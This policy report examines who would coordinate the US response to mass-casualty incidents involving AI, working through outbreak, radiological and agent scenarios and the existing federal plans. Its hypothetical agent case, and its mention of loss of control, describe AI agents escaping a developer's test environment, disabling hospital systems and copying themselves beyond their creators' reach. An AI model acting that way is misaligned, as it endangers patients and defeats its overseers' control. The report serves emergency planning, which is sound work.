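# Responding to AI-enabled mass-casualty incidents: who coordinates, and what emergency governance of frontier AI requires

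## What counts as an AI-enabled mass-casualty incident

An AI-enabled mass-casualty incident is an event that kills or injures many people, or imminently threatens to, and to which an AI system contributed materially. Examples include a bombing or disease outbreak in which the attacker had help from a chatbot, or a wave of hospital failures set off by runaway software. Emergency services have long experience with bombings, outbreaks and blackouts, but an AI-enabled incident also involves the private company that runs the model. That company may hold the best evidence about the attacker and may be the only party able to shut the software down. A response therefore has to bring together public health officers, police, security agencies and a handful of firms, most of which are in the United States.

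Much of the writing on AI emergencies is about preventing them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, say that they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. In that comparison, responding to an incident is the fire escape, and officials can't respond to an incident they haven't recognised. If they treat every shooting with a chat log as an AI emergency, they will soon exhaust their capacity to respond, but if they wait for proof that AI caused the deaths, they will act weeks late.

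### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. A developer is a company that trains a frontier model and usually also runs it for customers. During an incident, running the model matters more than having trained it, because a model on the developer's own servers can leave a record of what users asked, and the developer can close an account or switch off a function. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the developer cannot recall them. If someone steals the parameters of a closed model, its developer is in much the same position. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how the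 US government would cope with AI emergencies, includes such a theft as one of its three scenarios.

Responders have to stop the source of the harm and treat its consequences, and the people who can do one often cannot do the other. A doctor can treat a poisoned patient without knowing anything about AI, but only the company that runs a model, or someone who controls the computers it runs on, can turn it off.

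This is why a large event can have more than one lead agency, each with responsibility under a plan or law for directing one part of the response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance. It cites research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that the response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID formed during each crisis rather than before it.

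### Where the definition draws its lines

"Many" needs a number, if a rough one. Zhang and colleagues reckon that an AI catastrophe would mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which they match to the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and to California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. The casualty half of that will do here: dozens of people dead or injured, or in imminent danger of it. Billions in damage with nobody hurt is a disaster of another sort. (The laws that oblige developers to report incidents have definitions of their own.)

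Ordinary AI incidents are far less severe than a mass-casualty incident. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists, as incident 1697, a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That is a real harm and a matter for prosecutors, but it does not require an emergency response from senior government officials.

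Near misses are harder to classify. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news reports with the help of AI-generated explanations. In OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), the explanation distinguishes an "AI incident", where harm has happened, from an "AI hazard", where it could happen. This distinction is reasonable for statistics but poorly suited to emergencies, because the threats responders most want to catch, such as AI agents still moving through a hospital network, may not have hurt anyone yet. An imminent threat therefore counts as an incident here, and "near miss" means a danger that has passed, whether because someone stopped it or by luck.

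The hardest word to apply is "materially". People, including attackers, use chatbots for all sorts of things, so a chat log on a suspect's phone proves very little. A sensible test is whether, without the AI, the event would probably still have happened about as soon and hurt about as many people. If so, the AI did not contribute materially. It did if it made the event possible, brought it forward or made it worse. Nobody can run this test properly in the first hours, so responders will have to act on reasonable suspicion and leave the verdict to investigators.

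The school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows that the test can be hard to apply even with months to do it. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, two at home and six at the school. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she had repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and it had given her practical advice. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It decided not to alert the authorities, although some employees urged it to, and it found a second account only after the shooting.

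Months of practical advice is much more than mere presence, but advice about firearms is easy to find elsewhere, and it is hard to argue with confidence that fewer people would have died without the chatbot. The casualty count is also near the threshold. Mother Jones gives a combined figure of dozens "injured and traumatized", two of them severely wounded. On the strict test, the case is unproven. It is much clearer that a developer had a warning sign eight months ahead, which may be more useful to anyone designing a response.

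The definition excludes deliberate military use of AI. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) argues that AI already kills people because armed forces use it for surveillance and targeting. Such use may cause many deaths, and AI may contribute materially to them. But the state is using the system as it intends to, and that same state would otherwise run the emergency response. The remedy lies in the laws of war and in politics.

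### Three routes to harm

AI can contribute to such an event through misuse, through unauthorised action or through failure, and the route determines what "stopping the source" means.

In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and uses a model for knowledge, planning or code. Stopping the source means finding that person, cutting off their account, and checking whether anyone else has asked for the same things. If the model is open-weight, there may be no account to cut off.

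Unauthorised action occurs when AI agents do something that nobody with authority over them asked for, as in the 2026 break-ins by developers' agents. In such cases there may be no attacker to arrest. The most extreme form is what Zhang and colleagues call loss of control, in which an AI evades its creators and acquires the resources to copy itself.

In a failure incident, an AI system does its assigned job badly in a role where lives depend on it, such as dispatching ambulances or balancing a power grid. The first step is to return to manual operation, if enough people still know how to do the work.

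Mengesha and colleagues sort their scenarios partly by whether some actor intends the outcome and whether the decisive step happens autonomously or passes through a human. These two distinctions help to separate the routes. The outcome is intended in misuse but usually not in failure or unauthorised action. The routes can also mix. For example, a criminal who sets agents loose on a hospital has committed misuse, but responders will face the same runaway software as if nobody had intended the harm.

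Failure gets the least attention of the three. It is not a separate category in either Wasil and colleagues' scenarios (loss of control, a stolen model, biological weapons) or Mengesha and colleagues' four classes (concentration of power, loss of control, AI with biology, AI with cyber-attack), perhaps because regulators of aircraft and medical devices already deal with faulty machines. Governments seem to have the least existing capacity to respond to unauthorised action. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis but lacked nearly everything needed for loss of control. The pilot is weak evidence, since the team did its own rating and covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, but the difference is plausible because staff at health departments and cyber-defence agencies have done this kind of work before.

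### Three hypothetical cases

In the outbreak case, hospitals in two neighbouring states report a cluster of severe illness, and laboratory scientists suspect that someone engineered the pathogen. Police have a suspect, whose laptop holds months of conversations with a chatbot about biology. Some of the conversations are plainly innocent and others are ambiguous. Nobody can yet tell whether the pathogen was engineered, whether the chatbot's answers helped, or whether other users have received the same answers.

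In the radiological case, someone has spread radioactive material across a district of a large city. Thousands of people have left their homes and do not know whether they have taken in a dangerous dose. The suspect is dead, but a developer's servers hold the suspect's conversations with a frontier model, which may contain evidence of an accomplice or a second target. The developer matters because it holds these conversations, since switching the model off would not reduce the contamination.

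In the agent case, a developer is testing agents when some of them escape the test environment and disable hospital systems in several states. Hospitals divert ambulances and postpone operations. The agents are still running, some on computers the developer does not control, and the developer does not know how many there are. For some days, it will be hard to distinguish deaths caused by delayed care from deaths that would have happened anyway.

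Only the agent case clearly meets the definition. In the outbreak and radiological cases, AI's contribution is only suspected, and officials would have to decide how to treat that suspicion before they could confirm it.

### How serious the risk looks

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with dangerous biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the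 safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant.

This result is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because with only nine successes in all, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data do not settle the question. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. However, the models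 often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The larger caveat is that the trial used mid-2025 models, which are well behind the frontier of December 2026. The trial also did not test people who already had laboratory training.

Developers also assess how dangerous their own models are. Under a frontier safety policy, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company names in advance the capabilities it would consider dangerous, including help with biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It then tests its models for these and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. A high classification for biology or cyber is therefore a judgement about what a model could do in the wrong hands, not a finding that anyone has used it that way. In a crisis it would help investigators decide which models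 to look at first, but only roughly, because thresholds differ substantially between developers, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Planning an attack is easier than laboratory work, and AI models can do it. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) opens with that finding. An attacker with a plan must still do the physical work, and in biology at least, nearly everyone in the trial failed at this, with or without AI.

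### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, no public evidence credibly shows that AI made the difference in a mass-casualty event. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist use of the internet, counts more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, an average of between two and three per case. The Czech headline of Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* calls those deaths "confirmed", but the count is the organisation's own, and it measures whether attackers used AI, not whether the AI made a difference. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, examined twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a part. ICCT had found at least eleven plots involving generative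 AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

The strongest candidate besides Tumbler Ridge is the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT beforehand to research bomb-making. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregator's account of testimony to a British public inquiry, adds that the cell's engineer had also used YouTube, but it gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong, so it deserves some caution. If the YouTube detail is right, it weakens the claim that ChatGPT made the bomb possible.

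Juelich has perhaps the closest view of how an armed group uses these systems. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using frontier models to improve their weapons, tactics and security. In Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of her article, she writes that such cases "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold" that AI safety experts warn about. She is still concerned because small gains add up, and former members told her that AI had played an important part in learning to weaponise drones. In The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, other researchers say that chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, and that they worry more about the misuse of specialised AI systems in the life sciences.

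## Which agency leads in a biological, radiological or cyber emergency

If one of the three hypothetical cases happened today, US officials would use their existing plans for outbreaks, radiation and cyber-attacks, because they have little else. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not include AI risk. The older plans are detailed and name a lead agency for nearly every job that an outbreak or a radiological attack creates, but they are much less help when the source of the harm is software that has escaped from a company's test.

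### What a lead agency leads

A large emergency involves at least three jobs. Investigators have to find out who caused it and stop them from doing it again. Specialists have to deal with the hazard by identifying a pathogen, measuring radiation or repairing computers. And somebody has to provide shelter, transport, supplies and money to the people affected. A lead agency usually has only one of these jobs. Federal planners call the investigators' job "crisis management" and the other two "consequence management".

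In the American system, the agency leading an emergency response nearly always coordinates the other agencies rather than commanding them. This means it aligns their work without being able to give them orders, and each agency keeps its own legal powers.

President George W. Bush set the basic rules in February 2003 with *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*. Under it, the secretary of homeland security coordinates the federal response if any of four conditions holds: another federal agency asks for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for it, more than one federal agency has become substantially involved, or the president gives the secretary the job. All three hypothetical cases would meet the third condition within hours.

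But the homeland security secretary's role has limits. The attorney general, usually acting through the FBI, leads investigations of terrorism. The secretary of defense keeps command of any troops, and the secretary of state deals with foreign governments. Other agencies must cooperate with the homeland security secretary, but they keep their own powers and duties. Bush's directive gives White House assistants no authority to issue orders to agencies, so an adviser whom the president puts "in charge" of a crisis has to persuade agencies to act or ask the president to order it.

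Bush wanted the government to treat crisis management and consequence management as one function. Twenty years later, FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) accepted that some incidents may have a different lead agency for each. (FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that organises disaster relief.) This isn't necessarily a failure, because detectives and epidemiologists have different skills and work under different laws, and a single lead agency would still need both. But with two lead agencies, somebody above them has to settle their disputes.

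### What states decide, and what a declaration releases

Cities and states respond first, and in an outbreak they also hold most of the legal power. The state or local health department normally leads in its own area, and a state can declare a public health emergency. The federal government controls the borders and otherwise mostly supports state and local governments. After a radiological incident, state and local governments are also primarily responsible for protecting life and property around the site, but federal agencies may act immediately where they have the legal authority.

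Three federal declarations can expand the help available. The secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can declare a public health emergency. This gives access to a dedicated fund and lets the secretary suspend some legal requirements and approve a governor's request to reassign federally funded health workers to the emergency. The president can declare a national emergency, but that makes no powers available until the president specifies which laws the government will use. The president can also declare a disaster or emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. FEMA can then pay for aid to states and individuals and give other federal agencies specific tasks, called mission assignments.

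The declarations can also work together. In 2009 and 2020, declarations of a public health emergency and a national emergency jointly allowed the health secretary to waive certain Medicare, Medicaid and medical privacy rules.

Responders don't have to wait for an emergency declaration. HHS has broad powers in an outbreak whether or not its secretary declares an emergency, and FEMA can position people and supplies before the president signs a declaration. According to FEMA's planners, most biological incidents never get a Stafford Act declaration. A declaration matters mainly because it brings money and changes who leads the response.

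### Which plans are in force

Bush's directive ordered a single national plan for all hazards. That plan is now the National Response Framework. FEMA (2019) released the fourth edition in October 2019, and it appears to be still current. The framework groups federal agencies by function, such as public health and medical services. The fourth edition added an annex for a function that deals with businesses and infrastructure across sectors, which is probably the closest the framework comes to giving AI developers a role.

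The framework has more specific plans under it. The biological annex dates from May 2023, and FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) added to it in February 2025. The equivalent for radiation, FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), also dates from May 2023 and lists Bush's directive among its authorities.

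The cyber plans are older. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023), another part of the Department of Homeland Security, the government wrote the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 under Presidential Policy Directive 41, President Obama's directive on coordinating the response to cyber incidents. CISA published a revision for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), with a notice on the cover that the text was not the government's final position, and stopped taking comments on 14 February 2025. In late 2026, Matthews's Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* still described the revision as a draft. In an emergency, officials would apparently have to choose between a ten-year-old plan and a newer one that the government has never adopted.

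The table shows the leads under these plans and the laws behind them. The cyber row follows the draft.

| Hazard | Investigation | Health or technical response | Relief and other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | Nobody, unless officials suspect a crime | HHS | HHS; FEMA joins as co-lead after a Stafford Act declaration |
| Deliberate outbreak | FBI | HHS | HHS; FEMA joins as co-lead after a Stafford Act declaration |
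| Terrorist use of radioactive material that no owner controls | FBI | Energy Department teams provide technical leadership | Department of Homeland Security and FEMA |
| Major cyber-attack | FBI | CISA gives technical help to the organisations affected | Depends on who is hurt; HHS for patients |

### The outbreak case

In the first hours, the two state health departments lead. Hospitals report their patients to them, and they call the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency for infectious disease. When an attack comes to light through sick people, FEMA's planners ask for a federal conference call "as early as possible", without setting a deadline. If one of the government's BioWatch air samplers had detected the pathogen, officials would have to hold the call within two hours of confirming the result.

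The laboratory's suspicion brings in the FBI as a second lead agency. US policy is to treat any potential terrorist incident with a suspected weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, as real until the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. So from perhaps the sixth hour, the FBI leads the investigation and HHS leads the federal health response. Only the FBI may lead the formal evaluation of whether the threat is credible. It can also convene the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group, a crisis team in its operations centre, where FEMA runs a unit that advises on the consequences for the public.

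Meanwhile, the HHS assistant secretary for preparedness and response has to decide whether the health response needs other departments. Congress created this official's office in 2006, and it became a full operating division of HHS in 2022, according to FEMA's planners. A department-wide plan from June 2026 assigns duties to each HHS agency (HHS, 2026). If the response needs two or more departments, the biological annex calls for a task force led by a White House coordinator. By the end of the first day, the FBI, HHS and the White House coordinator could each have a claim to lead part of the federal response, and the states would still be in charge on the ground.

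Having two lead agencies can work when they want the same things, and the FBI and HHS mostly would. FEMA's planners expect them to consider a joint investigation, in which epidemiologists and detectives share findings as they emerge. Under the annex, health officials should pass on patients' names and laboratory results, and investigators should pass on what they learn about the pathogen and where people caught it. The planners acknowledge that the two sides generally wait to share information until they have confirmed a crime or an outbreak, but that an effective response needs them to share it earlier.

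Health officials and criminal investigators are more likely to disagree about publicity. A health officer would want every doctor in the region to know the symptoms that day, while a detective looking for an accomplice might prefer to wait another day. The government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of confirming a reportable event, and in a bioterrorism incident officials should coordinate with the attorney general before giving the organization information.

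The suspect's laptop is harder to assign to one agency. The FBI would take the chatbot conversations as evidence, and it should give HHS anything in them that helps identify the pathogen. Because preventing a second attack is also the FBI's job, it has good reason to ask the developer whether other users received the same answers. But somebody also has to judge whether those answers were accurate enough to help an attacker, which takes biologists and people who know the model. The annex doesn't give that task to anyone. It organises the response into six lines of effort, from tracking the disease to long-term recovery, and none of them deals with a chatbot that advised the suspect and is still open to the public.

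If the outbreak exceeds what the two states can handle, their governors ask for relief, and the president may make a Stafford Act declaration. Before a declaration, an HHS official can head the Unified Coordination Group, the body through which the agencies align their work. After one, a FEMA coordinating officer may head it in close collaboration with the HHS official. The declaration brings help, but the people running the response have to reorganise partway through.

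### When the lead moved in 2020

The lead in the federal response to COVID-19 changed twice in about three weeks. HHS led at first. At the end of January 2020 the White House set up a task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar, and on 26 February President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of it. On 13 March Trump declared a national emergency and also made what FEMA's planners describe as the first nationwide Stafford Act declaration for a biological incident. Six days later FEMA took over direction of federal operations from HHS.

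A large outbreak doesn't always require FEMA to lead. The CDC led the federal response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which infected about 61 million people in the United States and killed about 12,500. COVID-19 was far deadlier and created an enormous demand for supplies and transport, which FEMA handles and HHS does not. Bringing FEMA in was therefore probably right, but officials changed the arrangements in mid-March, when hospitals and states most needed to know whom to call. Under FEMA's 2023 annex, the two agencies now lead together as soon as the president makes a declaration in a large outbreak that comes with little or no notice.

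In 2022 GAO, the audit office of Congress, put HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies on its High-Risk List. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the health secretary leads the whole federal medical response to a public health emergency. The secretary also "shall establish" an agreement with other departments under which HHS takes operational control of their emergency medical assets when necessary. Such an agreement would give HHS a power of command that is rare in a system built on coordination. In a later review, HHS officials told GAO that the department had never used its authority to make one, and that it had not used a related power to coordinate other agencies, mainly because the national guidance was sufficient.

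This is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2020, when the law made HHS the leader of the medical response but the direction of operations still moved outside the department. An agreement might not have changed much, though. It would have settled who controlled the government's medical teams and stockpiles, but the president could still have put FEMA in charge.

Something similar could easily happen in the outbreak case. A developer that had built up its contacts at HHS might have to answer to a White House coordinator in the second week and to FEMA in the fourth.

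### The radiological case

Firefighters and police reach the scene first, and they may not know that it is radioactive until someone takes a reading. According to the annex, workplace safety rules mean that teams should not enter an area until they can measure the radiation there, which can slow the rescue. Environmental Protection Agency guidance allows rescuers to accept higher doses to save lives. City and state officials decide who should evacuate and who should stay indoors. They can ask for technical help from the Department of Energy's Radiological Assistance Program teams, which the department describes as "the Nation's Federal first responders" for radiological crises (Department of Energy, 2026).

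Officials have to presume terrorism, so the FBI arrives within hours, treats the contaminated district as a federal crime scene and sets up a command post nearby. In Washington, FEMA opens its national coordination centre. Specialists from several agencies meet there as the task force described in FEMA's *Nuclear Radiological Incident Task Force (NRITF)*, to advise on radiation and help senior officials decide what to do. The president will probably make a Stafford Act declaration. If the attacker used orphan material, which is radioactive material that no licensed owner controls, the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA lead the response and recovery. The annex assigns leads by type of incident, so the lead agency could change if investigators traced the material to a hospital or a factory.

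So two agencies lead the response on the same few streets. FEMA and the city want to move people out and wash the area down, while the FBI wants its evidence undisturbed. The annex clearly puts saving lives first. It gives less guidance on fear, which may cause more trouble than the radiation. FEMA's planners think that such a device is unlikely to expose people to high doses, and that its main effect is to make an area unusable, perhaps for years. But they expect people in uncontaminated districts to flee and block the roads, and people who don't need treatment to fill the hospitals. Residents will be looking for advice while the mayor, the governor, FEMA and the FBI all speak on television.

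Of the three cases, the radiological one is where the AI developer fits most easily into the existing plans. The developer deals only with the FBI, which asks for the suspect's conversations as evidence. If the conversations also show what the material is and how much there was, the FBI can pass that information to the Energy Department's experts, who already have a place on its crisis team.

The main doubt is about FEMA. A council that Trump set up in January 2025 to review the agency approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* reported that the members wrote it was "time to close the chapter on FEMA" and proposed a leaner successor, with far more of the work left to states. At least half of the recommendations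 need action by Congress, and the council allowed two to three years for the changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). The American Society of Civil Engineers' *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy* notes that the council would keep several things a mass-casualty response depends on, including the urban search and rescue teams, the National Disaster Medical System and the public alert system.

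FEMA has already become smaller. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management's presentation *DHS Shutdown Effects* (2026) lists a reduced federal response force, changes of leadership at FEMA, and funding shutdowns at its parent department that interrupted online training and payments to states. Nevada's officials now expect FEMA's help "only for truly significant events". A radiological attack on a large city would surely qualify, but the outbreak case might not in its first days, when there are only a few dozen patients and a laboratory's suspicion. State health departments would then have to manage alone for longer, and ASCE expects small and rural communities to be at the greatest risk if their states can't fill the gap.

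### The agent case

At first the hospitals know only that their systems have failed. They call their own technicians and report the failures to CISA, the FBI or both. The developer may understand the cause hours before the hospitals or the agencies do.

Under the cyber plans, federal agencies divide the work by task. CISA lists "threat response" and "asset response" among the plan's four lines of effort. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating and countering whoever is behind the attack. CISA provides asset response, which means technical help for the organisations under attack. Intelligence officials gather and analyse information about the threat. As Matthews describes the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal agencies in a major incident.

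These roles suit an attack by a criminal gang that has locked up hospital records, but no gang is involved in the agent case. The attorney general's lead role under Bush's directive covers terrorist acts and threats "by individuals or groups", which poorly describes a test that went wrong. The FBI would probably start investigating anyway, since nobody can tell escaped agents from human hackers in the first hours. Once the developer comes forward, the FBI is investigating a company whose engineers are also the bureau's best technical advisers, and the company's lawyers may not want those engineers to talk freely. The investigators need statements and preserved records, but the hospitals need the same engineers to spend the night looking for the remaining agents.

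CISA would have a different difficulty. It can help a hospital to clean its machines, and it can help the owner of any other computer on which the agents are running, provided that the owner knows and accepts the help. That leaves each organisation dealing with its own machines. The agents can move between machines, and if one owner is slow, they may return to a network that another has just cleaned. Somebody has to direct the search across all of them, and the plans don't clearly give that job to either agency. (Whether any agency could order a company to switch its systems off is a separate question about emergency powers.)

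Existing arrangements cover the patients better, because HHS leads the federal medical response to public health emergencies and to incidents under the national response plan, and can help states move patients and staff between hospitals. With several departments involved, the secretary of homeland security coordinates the response under Bush's directive. By the first evening the FBI, CISA, HHS, the homeland security secretary and the cyber coordination group would each have a recognised role. But the most urgent task, stopping the AI agents, would in practice fall to the developer, which can't reach all of them.

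Under the radiological annex, the owner of a nuclear facility is primarily responsible for managing the consequences within its boundary. It must also notify state and local governments, recommend protective measures to them and minimize the radiation hazard. A comparable rule for AI developers whose agents escape could require them to deal with the agents on their own computers, tell the government what they know about the others, and advise hospitals on what to disconnect. But unlike a reactor, escaped agents can run on other people's computers. A government agency would need to lead the response there, which is the harder half of the problem.

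Wasil and colleagues warned that AI risks could span several departments, and they urged the government to settle who is responsible for what before an emergency. They also proposed an AI emergency response unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. The unit would help most in the first hours, when someone has to recognise that the failures in several states have a single cause. As they describe it, the unit would not run the search for the agents, so officials would still have to choose between the FBI and CISA.

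## The White House and the choice of a coordinator for AI

On the first night of the agent case, the FBI wants the developer's engineers to give statements, and CISA wants them to keep searching for agents. The two agencies belong to different departments and neither can overrule the other, so the dispute goes up to the White House. Several people there could settle it, but as of December 2026, no public federal document puts any of them in charge of the response to an AI emergency. President Trump has issued an order and a memorandum on AI security and set up a task force, but all three deal mostly with what happens before an emergency.

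### Who at the White House can do what

A coordinator who cannot give orders can still call agencies to a meeting, make sure they have the same facts, propose who does what, and tell the president who is refusing. This can work if everyone believes that the president will back the coordinator. In October 2014, President Obama made Ron Klain, a lawyer and former White House aide, the coordinator of the response to Ebola. The health department and the armed forces worked with Klain even though he had no legal power over them.

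The president is the only person who can command across departments. He could settle the dispute by telling the FBI to postpone its interviews until morning. Congress has given some emergency powers to particular officials, such as the health secretary's power to declare a public health emergency, so the president has to get those officials to act and can dismiss any who won't. He can't give orders to a private company unless a law allows it. But he is limited most by time. He can make a few big decisions about the agents in a night, but he can't follow the search from one hospital to the next.

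Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, controls what reaches the president and how fast. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, calls her a central figure in the administration's response to AI security problems. She is probably the quickest route to a presidential decision, but she would be a poor choice to run the response itself, because every other crisis also passes through her office. Federal law also lets the president delegate his statutory powers only to agency heads and to officials who need Senate confirmation, so he could not delegate them to her.

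The National Security Council staff, who work for the national security adviser, convene the departments, prepare options and take disagreements to the president. After an attack on the country, they would normally run the meetings. But they can't give orders to the departments, and in 2026 their position on AI looked weak. According to Horizon, Trump's June order on AI gave the council no role, and press reports suggested that its cyber staff had not been central to drafting it. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser at the time, was also secretary of state.

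The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, heads a White House office that Congress created in 2021. By law, the director advises the president on cyber policy and leads planning for the government's response to major cyber-attacks, but may not direct a criminal investigation or a military operation. Cairncross could therefore prepare a plan for the agent case and bring everyone together to discuss it, but he couldn't make the FBI put off its interviews.

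### What Trump ordered in June 2026

Trump's order followed the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. The response to Mythos is the closest thing to a test of how the White House coordinates on AI, and personal initiative seems to have mattered more than any plan. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. He and Vice President JD Vance had also questioned technology executives about the security of their models, and Wiles joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic. Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then.

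Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as an instruction to protect the government's own systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

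A developer that joins the framework gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, says the framework is voluntary for now but could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

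Early access would help somewhat in the agent case, because NSA staff might already have tested the model behind the agents. It would help much less in the outbreak case, since a test of hacking ability doesn't show whether a chatbot's advice on biology was sound.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, with Treasury in the lead. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, and said it was already collecting flaws from across industries and ranking them by urgency. Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department run it with companies and open-source programmers. If the escaped agents were getting into hospitals through an unknown flaw, GOLD EAGLE could speed up the repair. But it wasn't set up to find the agents or shut them down.

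The White House's companion memorandum, *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI in defence and intelligence. It defines "AI incident response", but the term appears in none of its instructions, so no agency has the task. The definition is also too narrow for a mass-casualty incident, because it covers recovery from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems" and not harm that AI does to people. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the health or commerce secretary. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which might assign more tasks.

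In the memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. That could cause trouble in an emergency if the model that has to be stopped is one the military also uses. The developer may no longer be able to switch off the military's copy, and somebody with authority over both the Defense Department and the civilian response would have to decide what to do with it.

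### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, he ordered federal agencies that day to use the term where the law allows. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says that outside auditors assess the safety of the companies' AI under the accord, while company executives meet regularly to agree on good practice. Auditors can find weaknesses in advance, but their work doesn't give anyone authority during an incident.

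Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

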